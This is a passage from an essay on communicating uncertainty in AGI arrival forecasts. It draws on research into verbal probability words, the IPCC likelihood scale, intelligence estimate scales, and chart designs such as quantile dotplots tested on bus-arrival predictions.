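The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Erik Løhre have studied the language people use to estimate how long something will take, as AGI forecasts do. Researchers often ask what probability people attach to a word such as "possible". Teigen, Juanchich and Filkukova, in *Verbal Probabilities*, instead gave people a range of outcomes and asked which of them the word described. For example, they told people that a sample of laptop batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, then asked how long it was "certain" that a battery would last and how long it was "possible". People associated "certain" with low values and "possible" with high ones, including the maximum, which few batteries reach.

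People use "will" like "certain". Juanchich and colleagues report that people tend to use it for the lowest outcome in the range, even though that outcome has only a 5% to 10% chance. This makes some sense, because a battery that lasts three hours has also lasted an hour and a half. But a listener who takes "the battery will last 1.5 hours" as a prediction of when it will run out will think the battery is much worse than it probably is.

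Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, found that predictions of what "can" happen are extreme, yet people believe them to be probable. A speaker may therefore use "can" for the far end of a range while a listener takes it to mean a reasonable expectation.

With durations, the phrasing also determines which end of the range people have in mind. In three experiments, Løhre and Teigen (2014), in *How Fast Can You (possibly) Do It*, found that the time a task "possibly takes" suggests a high estimate, because the phrase draws attention to duration. What a person "can possibly do" suggests a low one, because it draws attention to speed. "Certainly" has the opposite effect in both cases. The invented forecaster from the first section, whose median was 5 years and whose 80% interval ran from 1.4 to 18 years, could therefore complete four similar sentences in very different ways:

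| Sentence | End of the range suggested | Her figure |
|---|---|---|
| "Developers could possibly build AGI in ..." | Early | 1.4 years |
| "AGI could possibly take ..." | Late | 18 years |
| "AGI will certainly take ..." | Early | 1.4 years |
| "Developers will certainly have built AGI in ..." | Late | 18 years |

None of these sentences contains her median. "Certainly" also overstates her confidence in the last two, because she sees a 10% chance that the date falls beyond each limit. An interviewer who asks how soon developers could build AGI will probably get an early date, and one who asks how long it might take will probably get a late one. If both publish their answers as "her timeline", she will seem to have changed her mind.

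Headlines about AGI often use these words. A PYMNTS headline said human-level intelligence "could" arrive by 2047, the year by which its chance reached 50% in the AI Impacts survey. A reader used to "could" describing the fastest possible result might take 2047 as the earliest realistic date, while one who reads it as "probably will" would be closer to the survey's forecast. The experiments don't show which reading is more common for calendar years, and the answer may depend on whether people welcome the event. Filkukova and Teigen's *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits* found that people thought the negative side effects that consumer products "can" have were more frequent than the intended benefits. If this applies to AI, "AI could take your job by 2030" will sound more likely than "AI could cure your illness by 2030".

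The word "will" is a poor choice for almost any AGI forecast because it conveys a probability close to 100%. The AI Futures Project used it in its November headline, softened only by "looks like".

### What a single date conveys

An Italian meteorologist complained to Gigerenzer and colleagues that journalists turned meteorologists' percentages into "it will rain or it will not rain". A newspaper that reports the median of an AGI forecast as "AGI in 2030" similarly removes the uncertainty.

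Toby Ord guessed that people hear "4 years" as roughly three to five. The temperature experiments give some reason to doubt this. The researchers asked participants for the highest and lowest temperatures that would not surprise them. Those who had seen only a single temperature gave a wider range than those who had also seen the 80% interval. The single-temperature group also expected more uncertainty than the forecasters did. Joslyn and Savelli report that people who see single-number forecasts correctly expect more uncertainty in forecasts made further ahead.

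Most people have seen weather forecasts miss by a few degrees hundreds of times, but they have no comparable experience with AGI forecasts. Ordinary temperature forecasts also don't prepare them for a forecast that can miss by much more on the late side than on the early side. "2030" would do less damage than Ord fears if people allowed for error in AGI forecasts as they do in weather forecasts, but their lack of experience makes that less likely. The reaction to AI 2027 supports Ord, since several critics and newspapers treated the year as a firm prediction, though they aren't a representative sample of the public.

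A date can also influence people's own estimates. Løhre told Science Norway that customers should avoid suggesting an unfounded time frame when they ask how long a job will take, because the suggestion can pull the estimate towards it. The year in a title like AI 2027 might have the same effect. Even readers who reject the scenario might say 2032 when they would otherwise have said 2045. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by asking people for estimates before and after they see the title. They could also tell people that a forecaster expects AGI in 2030 and ask for the earliest and latest years that would not surprise them.

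## Likelihood words and the IPCC's scale

People who find percentages too exact can call AGI "likely by 2035" instead. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) explains that people overwhelmingly prefer to describe likelihood in words, because words feel natural and an exact number can suggest more precision than anyone has. But people also tend to assume, wrongly, that everyone else understands the words as they do.

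One remedy is calibrated likelihood language, in which a published scale ties each word to a range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has used such a scale for over twenty years, and psychologists have tested it on thousands of readers.

### The IPCC's two scales

In the IPCC's 2007 report, its three working groups expressed uncertainty differently. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), the group on physical science mostly used likelihood, the group on impacts combined likelihood with confidence, and the group on reducing emissions had an approach of its own. IPCC scientists met in California in July 2010 to agree on one system, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The likelihood scale has seven standard terms and three optional ones:

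| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely (optional) | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not (optional) | Above 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely (optional) | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". The boundaries are deliberately fuzzy, so nobody needs to settle whether a chance is 65% or 67%.

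Confidence has a separate scale with five levels, from "very low" to "very high". It describes how good the evidence is and how much experts agree, not a probability. For example, a person who has tossed a coin a thousand times can have very high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. If she is asked how likely a candidate is to win an election in a country she knows nothing about, she might also answer 50%, but with very low confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors not to use "about as likely as not" for the second case, because the phrase should express a probability and not a lack of knowledge.

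Authors choose between the scales according to how much they know:

| What the authors can establish | What they report |
|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous, or they poorly understand what determines it | A description of the evidence and agreement, such as "limited evidence, medium agreement" |
| Its direction, but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise the description |
| Its order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise the description |
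| A range | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event or a range of outcomes | A likelihood |
| A full probability distribution | A graph or a set of percentiles, including the tails |

In the last two cases, authors should have high or very high confidence, and they don't have to state it. When there is enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a full distribution, or a numerical range such as 90–95%, to the likelihood words, which are the IPCC's best-known tool.

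Some of the other instructions would also suit an AI forecasting group. Groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, so each author should write down an estimate before the discussion starts. Authors should also report the chances of extreme outcomes, since an improbable event can still matter a lot. If one finding depends on another, they should judge the certainty of each separately.

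The IPCC has used the scale to show its conclusions becoming firmer. In 2001 it said that humans were "likely" to be causing global warming, and it raised this to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. Readers who know the scale can tell that the probability rose from more than 66% to more than 90% and then to more than 95%.

### What readers think the words mean

Few readers know the scale. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por tested 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois, 60% of them students, on 13 sentences based on the 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the report's authors meant, and the lowest and highest values they might have meant. One group saw only the sentences, and another could open the IPCC's scale at any time by clicking a button. Two others saw numbers beside each likelihood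 word, either the IPCC's range or a narrower one within it. The table gives the median estimates for the groups with and without numbers in the text.

| Term | IPCC's meaning | Words only | Words and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Volunteers' readings of the low terms were much further from the IPCC's definitions than their readings of the high ones. When the terms appeared without numbers, the median for "very likely" was only 4 percentage points below the IPCC's range for that term, while the median for "very unlikely" was 23 points above its range and no different from the median for plain "unlikely". Individual readings also varied widely. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, which Budescu and colleagues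 remark the IPCC can hardly have intended.

Access to the scale made little difference. Only 6% of people who could open it gave a range for "very likely" wholly within the IPCC's, compared with 3% of those who couldn't. Putting numbers in the sentence itself helped more, reducing the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%. Even so, at least half of the people who saw a range below 10% beside "very unlikely" answered 17% or more.

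The wording of the sentences may have caused some of the trouble. The researchers had too few sentences with low terms, so they made more by reversing the IPCC's findings. For example, volunteers had to judge a claim that it was "very unlikely" that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. Three of the six sentences with low terms contained a double negative like this, and anyone who missed the "not" would have answered with a high number. However, Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, which counts against this explanation.

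In 2012 the group repeated the test on a nationally representative sample of Americans. Respondents' answers varied with their politics and their views on climate change, but putting numbers beside the words helped people of all views. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that mean estimates in this line of research were 62% for "very likely" and 41% for "very unlikely". These estimates are only 21 points apart, while the IPCC's definitions are at least 80 points apart.

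The largest test, published in 2014, covered 24 countries and 17 languages and collected almost 11,000 valid responses. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority of participants took "very likely" to mean a chance of around 70%. Half of the design was familiar: one group read eight IPCC sentences with the scale available, and the other saw the numbers beside the words every time. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, gives the share of estimates that matched the IPCC's meaning:

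| Term | Scale available separately | Numbers beside the word |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Average | 27% | 40% |

Putting numbers beside the words roughly doubled the share of correct answers for the two extreme terms. It also made answers more similar across languages, which matters because readers in different countries can otherwise interpret the words very differently. *Lost in translation?*, which compared the British and Chinese public, found that British interpretations differed somewhat from the IPCC's, while Chinese interpretations differed much more and varied more from person to person.

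Yet 60% of the estimates were wrong even when the sentence gave the right range. Budescu told SciDev.Net (Verma, Howgego and Padma) that people's beliefs affect their estimates. Someone who doubts that the climate is changing might read "very likely (greater than 90%)" and answer 60% because that is her own estimate, although the question was about the authors' view. If many people did this, the experiments measured disagreement as well as misunderstanding, and no format can remove disagreement. The same would happen with AGI, because a reader who thinks it is a fantasy may understand "very likely (over 90%) by 2060" and still answer with a lower number.

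Putting the number in the same sentence as the likelihood word is easy, and it makes journalists more likely to quote both. The IPCC prints the numbers in a footnote to its summary for policymakers, so a journalist who quotes one sentence will probably omit them. In 2013 the New York Times and the Washington Post added the number for "extremely likely" themselves, but ABC News broadcast an IPCC official using the phrase without explaining it.

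Making the range as narrow as the evidence allows also helps. In the 2009 experiment, people who saw a five-point range beside "very likely" gave ranges of their own about 11 points wide, compared with 23 points for people who saw the IPCC's full range. Budescu therefore recommends letting authors write, for example, "likely (65%–75%)" when they know enough.

### Changing the definitions

Another option is to redefine the terms to match how the public already understands them. Ho and colleagues asked more than 300 Americans what four of the IPCC's terms meant to them and set each boundary at the probability where the best-fitting term changed. They then compared the new ranges with estimates that British and Australian participants had given for IPCC sentences. With the better of two versions, 50% of British and 45% of Australian estimates fell within the new ranges. Only 27% and 25% fell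 within the IPCC's ranges, even though the participants had the IPCC's scale in front of them.

Part of this improvement comes from widening the range for "very likely" from 10 points to 25, because more answers will fall inside it however people interpret the phrase. With the wider range, an author who wants to distinguish an 80% chance from a 95% chance would need another word or a number.

Intelligence agencies have had the same problem for longer. Sherman Kent, who helped found the CIA's Office of National Estimates, proposed a standard scale for intelligence reports, but it left gaps between its ranges and he based it on no systematic research into how analysts or their readers understood the words. The US National Intelligence Council later ranked eight terms without giving them numbers. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has since added the numbers, in a directive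 known as ICD 203. Britain's Defence Intelligence had its own yardstick when Ho and colleagues compared the two in 2015, and the agencies of these close allies disagreed about every term:

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence | UK Defence Intelligence, 2015 | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% | 75–85% | 75–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 55–70% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 15–20% | 15–40% |
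| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | Under 10% ("highly unlikely") | 0–15% |

An American intelligence analyst can call a 60% chance "likely", while an IPCC author has to call it "about as likely as not" or "more likely than not". The British yardstick had no term for an 87% chance. A government official who reads both climate reports and intelligence assessments therefore has to interpret the same words on different scales, and if a forecast of AGI's arrival uses "likely" without a number, she can't tell which scale applies.

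Researchers who study how IPCC authors use the scale have criticized it too. *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, notes that the IPCC had not updated the framework since 2010, despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales were unclear. It also found that authors' use of confidence terms had kept growing. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that the likelihoods have no single statistical meaning, because the IPCC calculates some with methods that treat probability as a long-run frequency and others with methods that treat it as a degree of belief. In his view, "likely" expresses only how compatible the evidence is with a claim according to some method. AGI forecasters have less of this problem because they generally present their probabilities as their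 own degrees of belief.

The wording of the Seventh Assessment Report isn't final. The IPCC (2026) opened the first draft on physical science to expert review from 10 August to 2 October 2026, the first of several rounds.

### What probability did Anthropic express?

AI companies usually make their forecasts in ordinary words, with no scale behind them. Anthropic has said several times that "powerful AI" may arrive around the end of 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, and can run as millions of copies. In late 2025 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to work out how probable Anthropic thought this was. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* collects several versions of the forecast:

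| Where it appeared | Wording | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* | "could come as early as 2026" but might "take much longer" | 2026 at the earliest |
| Anthropic's submission to the White House science office | "could emerge as soon as" | Late 2026 or 2027 |
| The same submission | "will be built during this Administration" | Before late January 2029 |
| Anthropic's post about the submission, March 2025 | "we expect" | Late 2026 or early 2027 |

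The post attributes the words "we expect" to Amodei's essay, but in the essay he wrote only the much weaker "could".

Redwood Research thought Anthropic's "we expect" sounded like a probability above 50%, and its "could" sounded more like a substantial chance, perhaps above 25%. It guessed that "will be built during this Administration" implied about 80% for the later deadline. It ultimately assumed around 50% for early 2027. On the IPCC's scale, 25% is "unlikely" and anything above 50% is "more likely than not", so Anthropic's statements could support opposite descriptions of the same forecast.

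The choice also determines how far apart Anthropic and its critics were. Redwood Research's author gave powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance, which the IPCC would call "very unlikely", and still considered that high enough to be very concerning. A forecast of 25% is about four times as high as his, and one of 50% is about eight times as high. (His 6% dates from before the faster progress that led the AI 2027 authors to return to 2027, so it may not be his view now.)

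Even a number would not have made the forecast fully clear, because the event and the deadline were vague. Redwood Research had to propose its own test, under which the forecast fails if AI obviously can't do any of three things by the start of July 2027: carry out nearly all AI research and development, do nearly all the remote scientific research of a typical company, or do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. It also had to decide when "early 2027" ends, and considered both April and June. In 2009, Budescu and colleagues had recommended keeping uncertainty about an event's probability separate from ambiguity about what the event is. One of their examples was an IPCC sentence about a "large abrupt transition" in ocean currents. Readers may disagree about the probability of such a transition only because they disagree about what counts as large and abrupt, and the term "powerful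 AI" is at least as vague.

### What "likely by 2035" leaves out

If a company adopted the IPCC's scale and announced that AGI, on a stated definition, was likely by the end of 2035, readers would know that it put the probability by that date at 66% or more. They couldn't tell whether it meant 70% or 99%, and they would learn almost nothing about any other date.

The invented forecaster from the first section, with a median of 5 years and a σ of 1, could make this announcement at the end of 2026. So could a second forecaster with a median of 8 years and a much narrower lognormal curve (σ = 0.2). Both give a 72% chance of arrival within 9 years. That chance is the share of a bell curve below ln(9 / median) / σ, which is about 0.59 standard deviations above the centre for both forecasters.

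| AGI by the end of | Wide forecast (median 5 years) | Narrow forecast (median 8 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 18% | Under 0.1% |
| 2031 | 50% | 1% |
| 2035 | 72% | 72% |
| 2044 | 90% | Over 99.9% |

The two forecasters make the same public statement, but the first thinks a government should be ready for AGI before its next election, while the second would be astonished to see it so soon.

Knowing the shape of the curve wouldn't solve this, because "likely" covers too wide a range of probabilities. With σ fixed at 1, "likely by 2035" could mean a 66% chance within 9 years, which implies a median of about 6 years, or a 99% chance, which implies a median of less than 1 year.

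Under a strict reading of the IPCC's guidance, forecasters probably couldn't assign a likelihood to AGI arriving by a given date. Experts' estimates differ by decades and there is no past case to check them against, so the guidance would call for something like "limited evidence, low agreement" instead. AI forecasters are right not to go that far, because those words wouldn't help a government decide whether to prepare for 2030 or 2080. They could still report likelihood and confidence separately, as the IPCC does, by writing "about 70% by 2035, with low confidence" and explaining why confidence is low. Otherwise, readers may assume that a forecast using the IPCC's terms is based on the same kind of evidence as the IPCC's findings.

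The first forecaster could convey more by giving several dates instead of one. She could call AGI very unlikely by the end of 2027 (5%), about as likely as not by 2031 (50%), likely by 2035 (72%) and very likely by 2046 (92%), which gives four points on her cumulative curve. But if people read these words as the volunteers in Illinois did, they would take "very unlikely" to mean 33% instead of her 5%, or 17% with the IPCC's range printed beside it. The distortion would be worst for the early dates, where an exaggerated chance could cause the most alarm. Since she already has the four percentages, she could follow Mastrandrea and colleagues' preference and publish those without the words.

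## Which charts of uncertain dates people read correctly

Four percentages leave out all the dates between them. A chart can show the whole forecast, but people get from it only what its design makes easy to see. The best evidence on charts of uncertain dates comes from studies of predicted arrival times for city buses. Like an AGI forecast, a bus prediction covers a range of possible arrival times, with a longer tail on the late side.

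### What each chart lets a reader find

The invented forecaster from the first section had a median of 5 years and an 80% interval of 1.4 to 18 years. She could draw her forecast as an interval bar, a density curve or a cumulative curve. She could also use a quantile dotplot, which shows a small number of equally likely dates as dots, or an animation that shows one possible date after another. The table shows what a reader must do with each chart to answer three questions.

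| Chart | Chance of arrival within 5 years | Median | Most likely date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bar | Guess | Guess, unless the bar marks it | Guess |
| Density curve | Judge what share of the area lies left of 5 | Find the date that halves the area | Find the peak |
| Cumulative curve | Read the height at 5 | Find where the curve crosses 50% | Find where the curve is steepest |
| Quantile dotplot | Count the dots left of 5 | Count half of the dots | Find the tallest column |
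| Animation | Keep a tally of the dates before 5 | Remember the dates and sort them | Notice where dates cluster |

An interval bar gives the least information, and its width is misleading. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) notes that the area of a density curve and the number of dots in a dotplot show probability directly, while the width of an interval bar does not. The two halves of the invented forecaster's bar look the same, but the half before its midpoint of 9.7 years holds 65% of her probability and the half after it holds only 15%.

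### How to draw a quantile dotplot

Kay, Kola and colleagues, in *When (ish) is My Bus?* (2016), introduced the quantile dotplot as an alternative to the density curve on phone screens. To draw one with 20 dots, a forecaster can divide her probability into 20 equal parts of 5% and put a dot in the middle of each. The dots then fall at the 2.5th percentile, the 7.5th, and so on up to the 97.5th. For a lognormal forecast, the position of dot number i is

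median × exp(σ × z),

where z is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share (i − 0.5)/20 of the area below it. For the first dot, z is −1.96, so with a median of 5 and a σ of 1 the dot falls at 5 × exp(−1.96) ≈ 0.7 years. The tenth falls at 4.7 years, the eleventh at 5.3 and the last at 35.5. The forecaster then stacks the dots that lie close together. Here each column covers one year, and the axis shows years from the forecast date:

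```
   o
   o o o o   o
 o o o o o o o o   o o   o     o           o                           o
|---------|---------|---------|---------|---------|---------|---------|--
0         5         10        15        20        25        30        35
```

Each of the 20 dots represents a 5% chance. To find the chance that AGI arrives within five years, a reader counts the dots to the left of the 5. There are 10, so the chance is 50%. Four dots fall in the first two years, which gives 20% (the exact figure is 18%), and five fall after year 10, which gives 25% (exactly, 24%). With the dots placed this way, a count is never off by more than half a dot, or 2.5 percentage points.

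Readers can also start with a probability and count dots to find a date. A planner who accepts a 1 in 10 chance of being unprepared can count two dots from the left. Her deadline then falls between the second dot, at 1.2 years, and the third, at 1.6.

Kay and colleagues also considered placing the dots at dates picked at random from the forecast, but this could produce a very different picture each time. If the invented forecaster picked 20 dates this way, the number within five years would typically be about two too high or too low. About one picture in eight would have no dots in the first 1.4 years, even though she gives that period a 10% chance.

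### Estimating when a bus will come

Kay and colleagues tested four charts of bus arrival predictions on 541 people, 90% of whom already used the prediction app OneBusAway. The predictions came from a model of about two weeks of real arrivals in Seattle. Each participant saw a density curve, a dotplot with 20 dots, a dotplot with 100 dots and a "stripeplot", which uses 50 thin lines instead of dots. A short tutorial came before each chart.

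The participants used each chart in a different everyday situation. In one, they wanted to buy a coffee before the bus came, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to estimate the chance that the bus would arrive within ten minutes. A question about the chance of AGI within ten years has the same form.

The researchers measured two kinds of error. Bias is how far people's answers are too high or too low on average, and variance is how much the answers scatter. They cared more about scatter, because someone who uses an app every day can learn to correct for a constant bias. People slightly overestimated the probabilities with all four charts, possibly because of the long right tails. The scatter differed more:

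| Chart | Standard deviation of the answers when the true chance is 50% |
|---|---|
| Dotplot, 20 dots | 11 percentage points |
| Dotplot, 100 dots | 13 percentage points |
| Density curve | 13 percentage points |
| Stripeplot | 16 percentage points |

People read a chart of 20 dots slightly better than a density curve. Even with the best chart, an answer of 40% or 60% would be quite normal when the correct answer was 50%.

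The number of dots matters because people can recognise up to about four at a glance, and the columns in a 20-dot chart are rarely taller than that. With 100 dots, people probably gave up counting and judged the area, which would explain why they did no better than with a density curve. People also rated their confidence higher with 20 dots, at an average of 81 out of 100, compared with 73 for 100 dots. More confident answers tended to be more accurate only with 20 dots, and that relationship was weak.

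Participants found the density curve more visually appealing, rating it 66 out of 100 and the 20-dot chart 43. Dotplots also need an explanation. In a pilot for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), people who had never seen a quantile dotplot thought it looked fuzzier than a density curve. In a second pilot, where the researchers first explained how dotplots work, people ranked them as more concrete than density curves. A newspaper that prints a dotplot without a caption would probably lose most of the chart's advantage.

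People still wanted to see a single predicted time. In an early design, Kay and colleagues put it at the right-hand edge of the screen, where people could read it and pay too little attention to the chart. They then moved it onto the distribution, so that anyone who looked for the time would also see the spread. An AGI forecaster could likewise print the median year inside the chart instead of in the heading.

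### Deciding when to leave

Being able to estimate a probability doesn't guarantee a good decision. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) asked 408 Americans to choose when to arrive at a bus stop, up to 40 times each, for money. Each person used one of ten displays throughout. In one of the three scenarios, people earned 8 coins a minute while watching television at home and 14 a minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 a minute at the bus stop. After each choice, the computer picked a bus arrival time at random from the forecast and showed them whether they had caught the bus.

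To remove the effect of luck, the researchers calculated what each choice would earn on average over all possible arrival times, then divided this by the average earnings of the best choice. By the last decision, people with a 50-dot chart reached 97% of the optimum, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a single predicted time. Their choices were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3 points instead of about 7.

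The cumulative curve did nearly as well, followed by the 20-dot chart. Density curves and interval bars did worse. The cumulative curve's success was surprising because Kay and colleagues report that a 1987 experiment by Ibrekk and Morgan found that people were unfamiliar with such curves and had trouble using them without training. Fernandes and colleagues had inverted their curve, so it started at 100% and fell, showing the chance at each minute that the bus had still not come, which is what a person deciding when to leave wants to know. The equivalent curve for AGI would show the chance that it has not arrived by each year. For the invented forecaster, that curve would fall to 50% at 5 years and to 10% at 18 years.

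Three of the displays used only text and gave the time after which the bus had a 60%, 85% or 99% chance of arriving. People shown the 60% or 99% version made decisions nearly as good as those of people shown the 20-dot chart, but people shown the 85% version did little better than those given no information about uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues think a single probability suits some decisions and not others, while a chart lets people choose the level of risk that fits their own case. A forecaster who publishes only the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving helps an official who has to prepare for early arrival, but not a student choosing a career.

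Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, later calculated that someone in this experiment who never looked at a chart and always arrived at the same well-chosen time would earn 90% to 96% of the optimum, depending on the scenario, which makes 97% much less impressive. The participants also had little reason to study the charts, since reading them perfectly for all 40 decisions would have earned less than 30 cents extra.

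Wu and colleagues then scored all the decisions instead of only the last one, and got a different ranking. Text with a 60% chance came first in two scenarios. Text with an 85% chance, which had come last in the original ranking, came first in the other. The 50-dot chart came fourth out of ten in two scenarios and eighth in one. Some of the disagreement may arise because Wu and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original payoffs exactly.

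Both analyses found that people did badly with interval bars. According to Wu and colleagues, people with interval bars had the most trouble turning what they had learned into a good choice, and people with cumulative curves had the least. In one scenario, people with interval bars earned slightly less than someone who ignored the forecast would have. The bus studies are fairly good evidence against using an interval bar alone, but they don't settle whether dots or a cumulative curve should replace it.

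### Showing one possible date at a time

An animated chart can show possible outcomes one at a time. This would suit the AI Futures Project's model, which already produces thousands of simulated arrival dates. According to Kay and colleagues, Hullman, Resnick and Adar found in 2015 that people made more accurate estimates in some tasks with such animations than with error bars or violin plots (mirrored density curves).

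Animated charts that show one possible date at a time take longer to read. If the true chance of arrival within five years is 50%, the share of dates under five years that a viewer sees has a standard error of √(0.25/n) after n dates, which is about 11 percentage points after 20 dates and 5 points after 100. A viewer would have to watch and tally 100 dates to reach the smaller error, while a reader of the 20-dot chart can count the answer in seconds.

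*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) compared intervals, density curves, dotplots with 20 dots, and animations. Participants managed an imaginary sports team and decided whether a new player would improve its chance of winning by enough to justify his cost. They also estimated how likely the team was to score more with him than without him. When Wu and colleagues reanalysed these estimates, they found that people had extracted the most information from the dotplots and the least from the animations, perhaps because people stopped watching the animations too soon.

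A static chart can show many samples too. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) describes "spaghetti plots", which draw each model's prediction as a separate line. Viewers must judge uncertainty from how close together the lines are, which is harder than counting.

### Bars and cones that look like boundaries

Some charts make people see a difference that isn't in the forecast. In *Error Bars Considered Harmful* (2014), Correll and Gleicher showed 96 people charts of election polls, snowfall forecasts or expected financial returns. Each chart had an average with a margin of error and a red dot marking one possible outcome. Participants rated how likely that outcome was, from 1 to 7.

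In the ordinary bar chart, a solid bar rose from the bottom axis to the average. People who saw it thought a red dot inside the bar was more likely than one above the bar at the same distance from the average, although the two were equally likely. The bar seems to contain some outcomes and exclude others. Box plots, violin plots and charts with fading colour look the same on both sides of the average, and people who saw them did not make this mistake.

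The problem affects bars that start at an axis, so it should not affect an interval bar that runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. But a designer could easily draw a solid bar from today to a forecaster's median year, with the early dates inside the bar and the late ones outside. Early dates might then look likelier than they are. The invented forecaster does think arrival 3 years from now is about twice as likely as arrival 7 years from now, but the bar could make that difference look larger.

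Correll and Gleicher also tested putting the margin of error in text below the chart, as news organisations often do with polls. They showed 48 people an election poll as a bar chart. When the chart included error bars, people judged correctly in 92% of trials whether the candidate would probably do better or worse than a stated result. When the margin of error appeared only in the text, they were correct in 62% of trials but more confident in their answers.

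This seems to conflict with the temperature forecasts in an earlier section, which people understood better as text than as a picture. But that text replaced the whole picture, while here people had to combine a number in the caption with a bar in the chart. Readers would have to do the same with a chart of AGI's arrival captioned, for example, "80% interval: 2027 to 2070".

A forecast cone can mislead people in a similar way. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* explains that a cone widens over time because predictions further ahead are less certain, and central banks' fan charts have the same shape. The best-known cone is the US National Hurricane Center's, which shows on a map where the centre of a storm will probably go. Some people think the widening means the storm will grow, and others assume that places outside the cone are safe. But wind and floods can do damage well outside the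 cone, and the centre of the storm sometimes leaves it.

People who read the cone as the size of the storm also make what Joslyn and Savelli call the deterministic construal error, because they mistake uncertainty about the path for a fact about the weather. Treating the edge as a boundary could be especially harmful with AGI forecasts. In August 2026, Eli Lifland gave an interval for the Automated Coder that began in June 2027. Someone who saw it drawn as a bar might conclude that the Automated Coder could not arrive before then, although he gave a 10% chance that it would.

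### How far the bus results apply to AGI

People in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues made up to 40 decisions and saw the result of each one immediately. With the best displays, this practice improved their decisions by about 5 percentage points, as much as the 50-dot chart's final advantage over a single predicted time. People can't practice this way with AGI forecasts, so the results from participants' first few decisions are more relevant than those from their last.

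A bus forecaster, unlike an AGI forecaster, can check her curve against thousands of past arrivals. People in the pilot for *From Delays to Densities* thought dots looked more concrete than a smooth curve once they understood the dots, so dots could make an AGI forecast seem more reliable than it is. An AGI forecaster could state her confidence in the forecast separately, as the IPCC does. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that people make more cautious decisions when a chart comes with such a statement.

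A more practical difficulty is fitting a wide forecast on the page. Fernandes and colleagues chose bus forecasts that were neither very narrow nor very wide, and all of them fitted on a short timeline. In the 20-dot chart above, 15 of the dots are in the first ten years, which take up just over a quarter of the axis. Toby Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, so two of his 20 dots would lie beyond a century.

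A designer could use a logarithmic axis, on which each doubling of the time takes up the same width. But equal widths would then cover unequal numbers of years, so the dots would pile up in different places. The invented forecaster's tallest column would move from about 2 years to about 5 and would no longer show her most likely year.

Cutting off the late dates is worse, because it makes the earlier dates look more likely. The LEAP panel's forecast came to roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and an 80% chance before 2100. In a 20-dot chart, 8 dots would fall by 2050, 8 would fall between 2050 and 2100, and the remaining 4 would have no date. If the designer left those 4 out, a reader would count 8 dots out of 16 and conclude that the chance by 2050 was 50%. The designer could avoid this by putting the 4 dots in a separate box at the right, labelled "after 2100 or never".

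## Central bank fan charts

In February 1996 the Bank of England began publishing its inflation forecast as a fan chart, which shows a future quantity as shaded bands that widen with time, each holding a stated share of the probability. Its audience was a whole country, far larger than the few hundred people in each of the bus experiments. Traders, journalists and politicians had 28 years to get used to the chart before Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended in 2024 that the Bank drop it.

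### Why the Bank redrew its forecast

Britain adopted an inflation target in 1992. Because interest rates take a long time to affect prices, the Bank of England had to judge where inflation was heading, and in February 1993 it began publishing a two-year forecast. The chart showed a central line with a band that extended above and below it by the average size of the Bank's forecast errors over the previous ten years. If such errors follow a bell curve, inflation should fall inside the band about 57% of the time.

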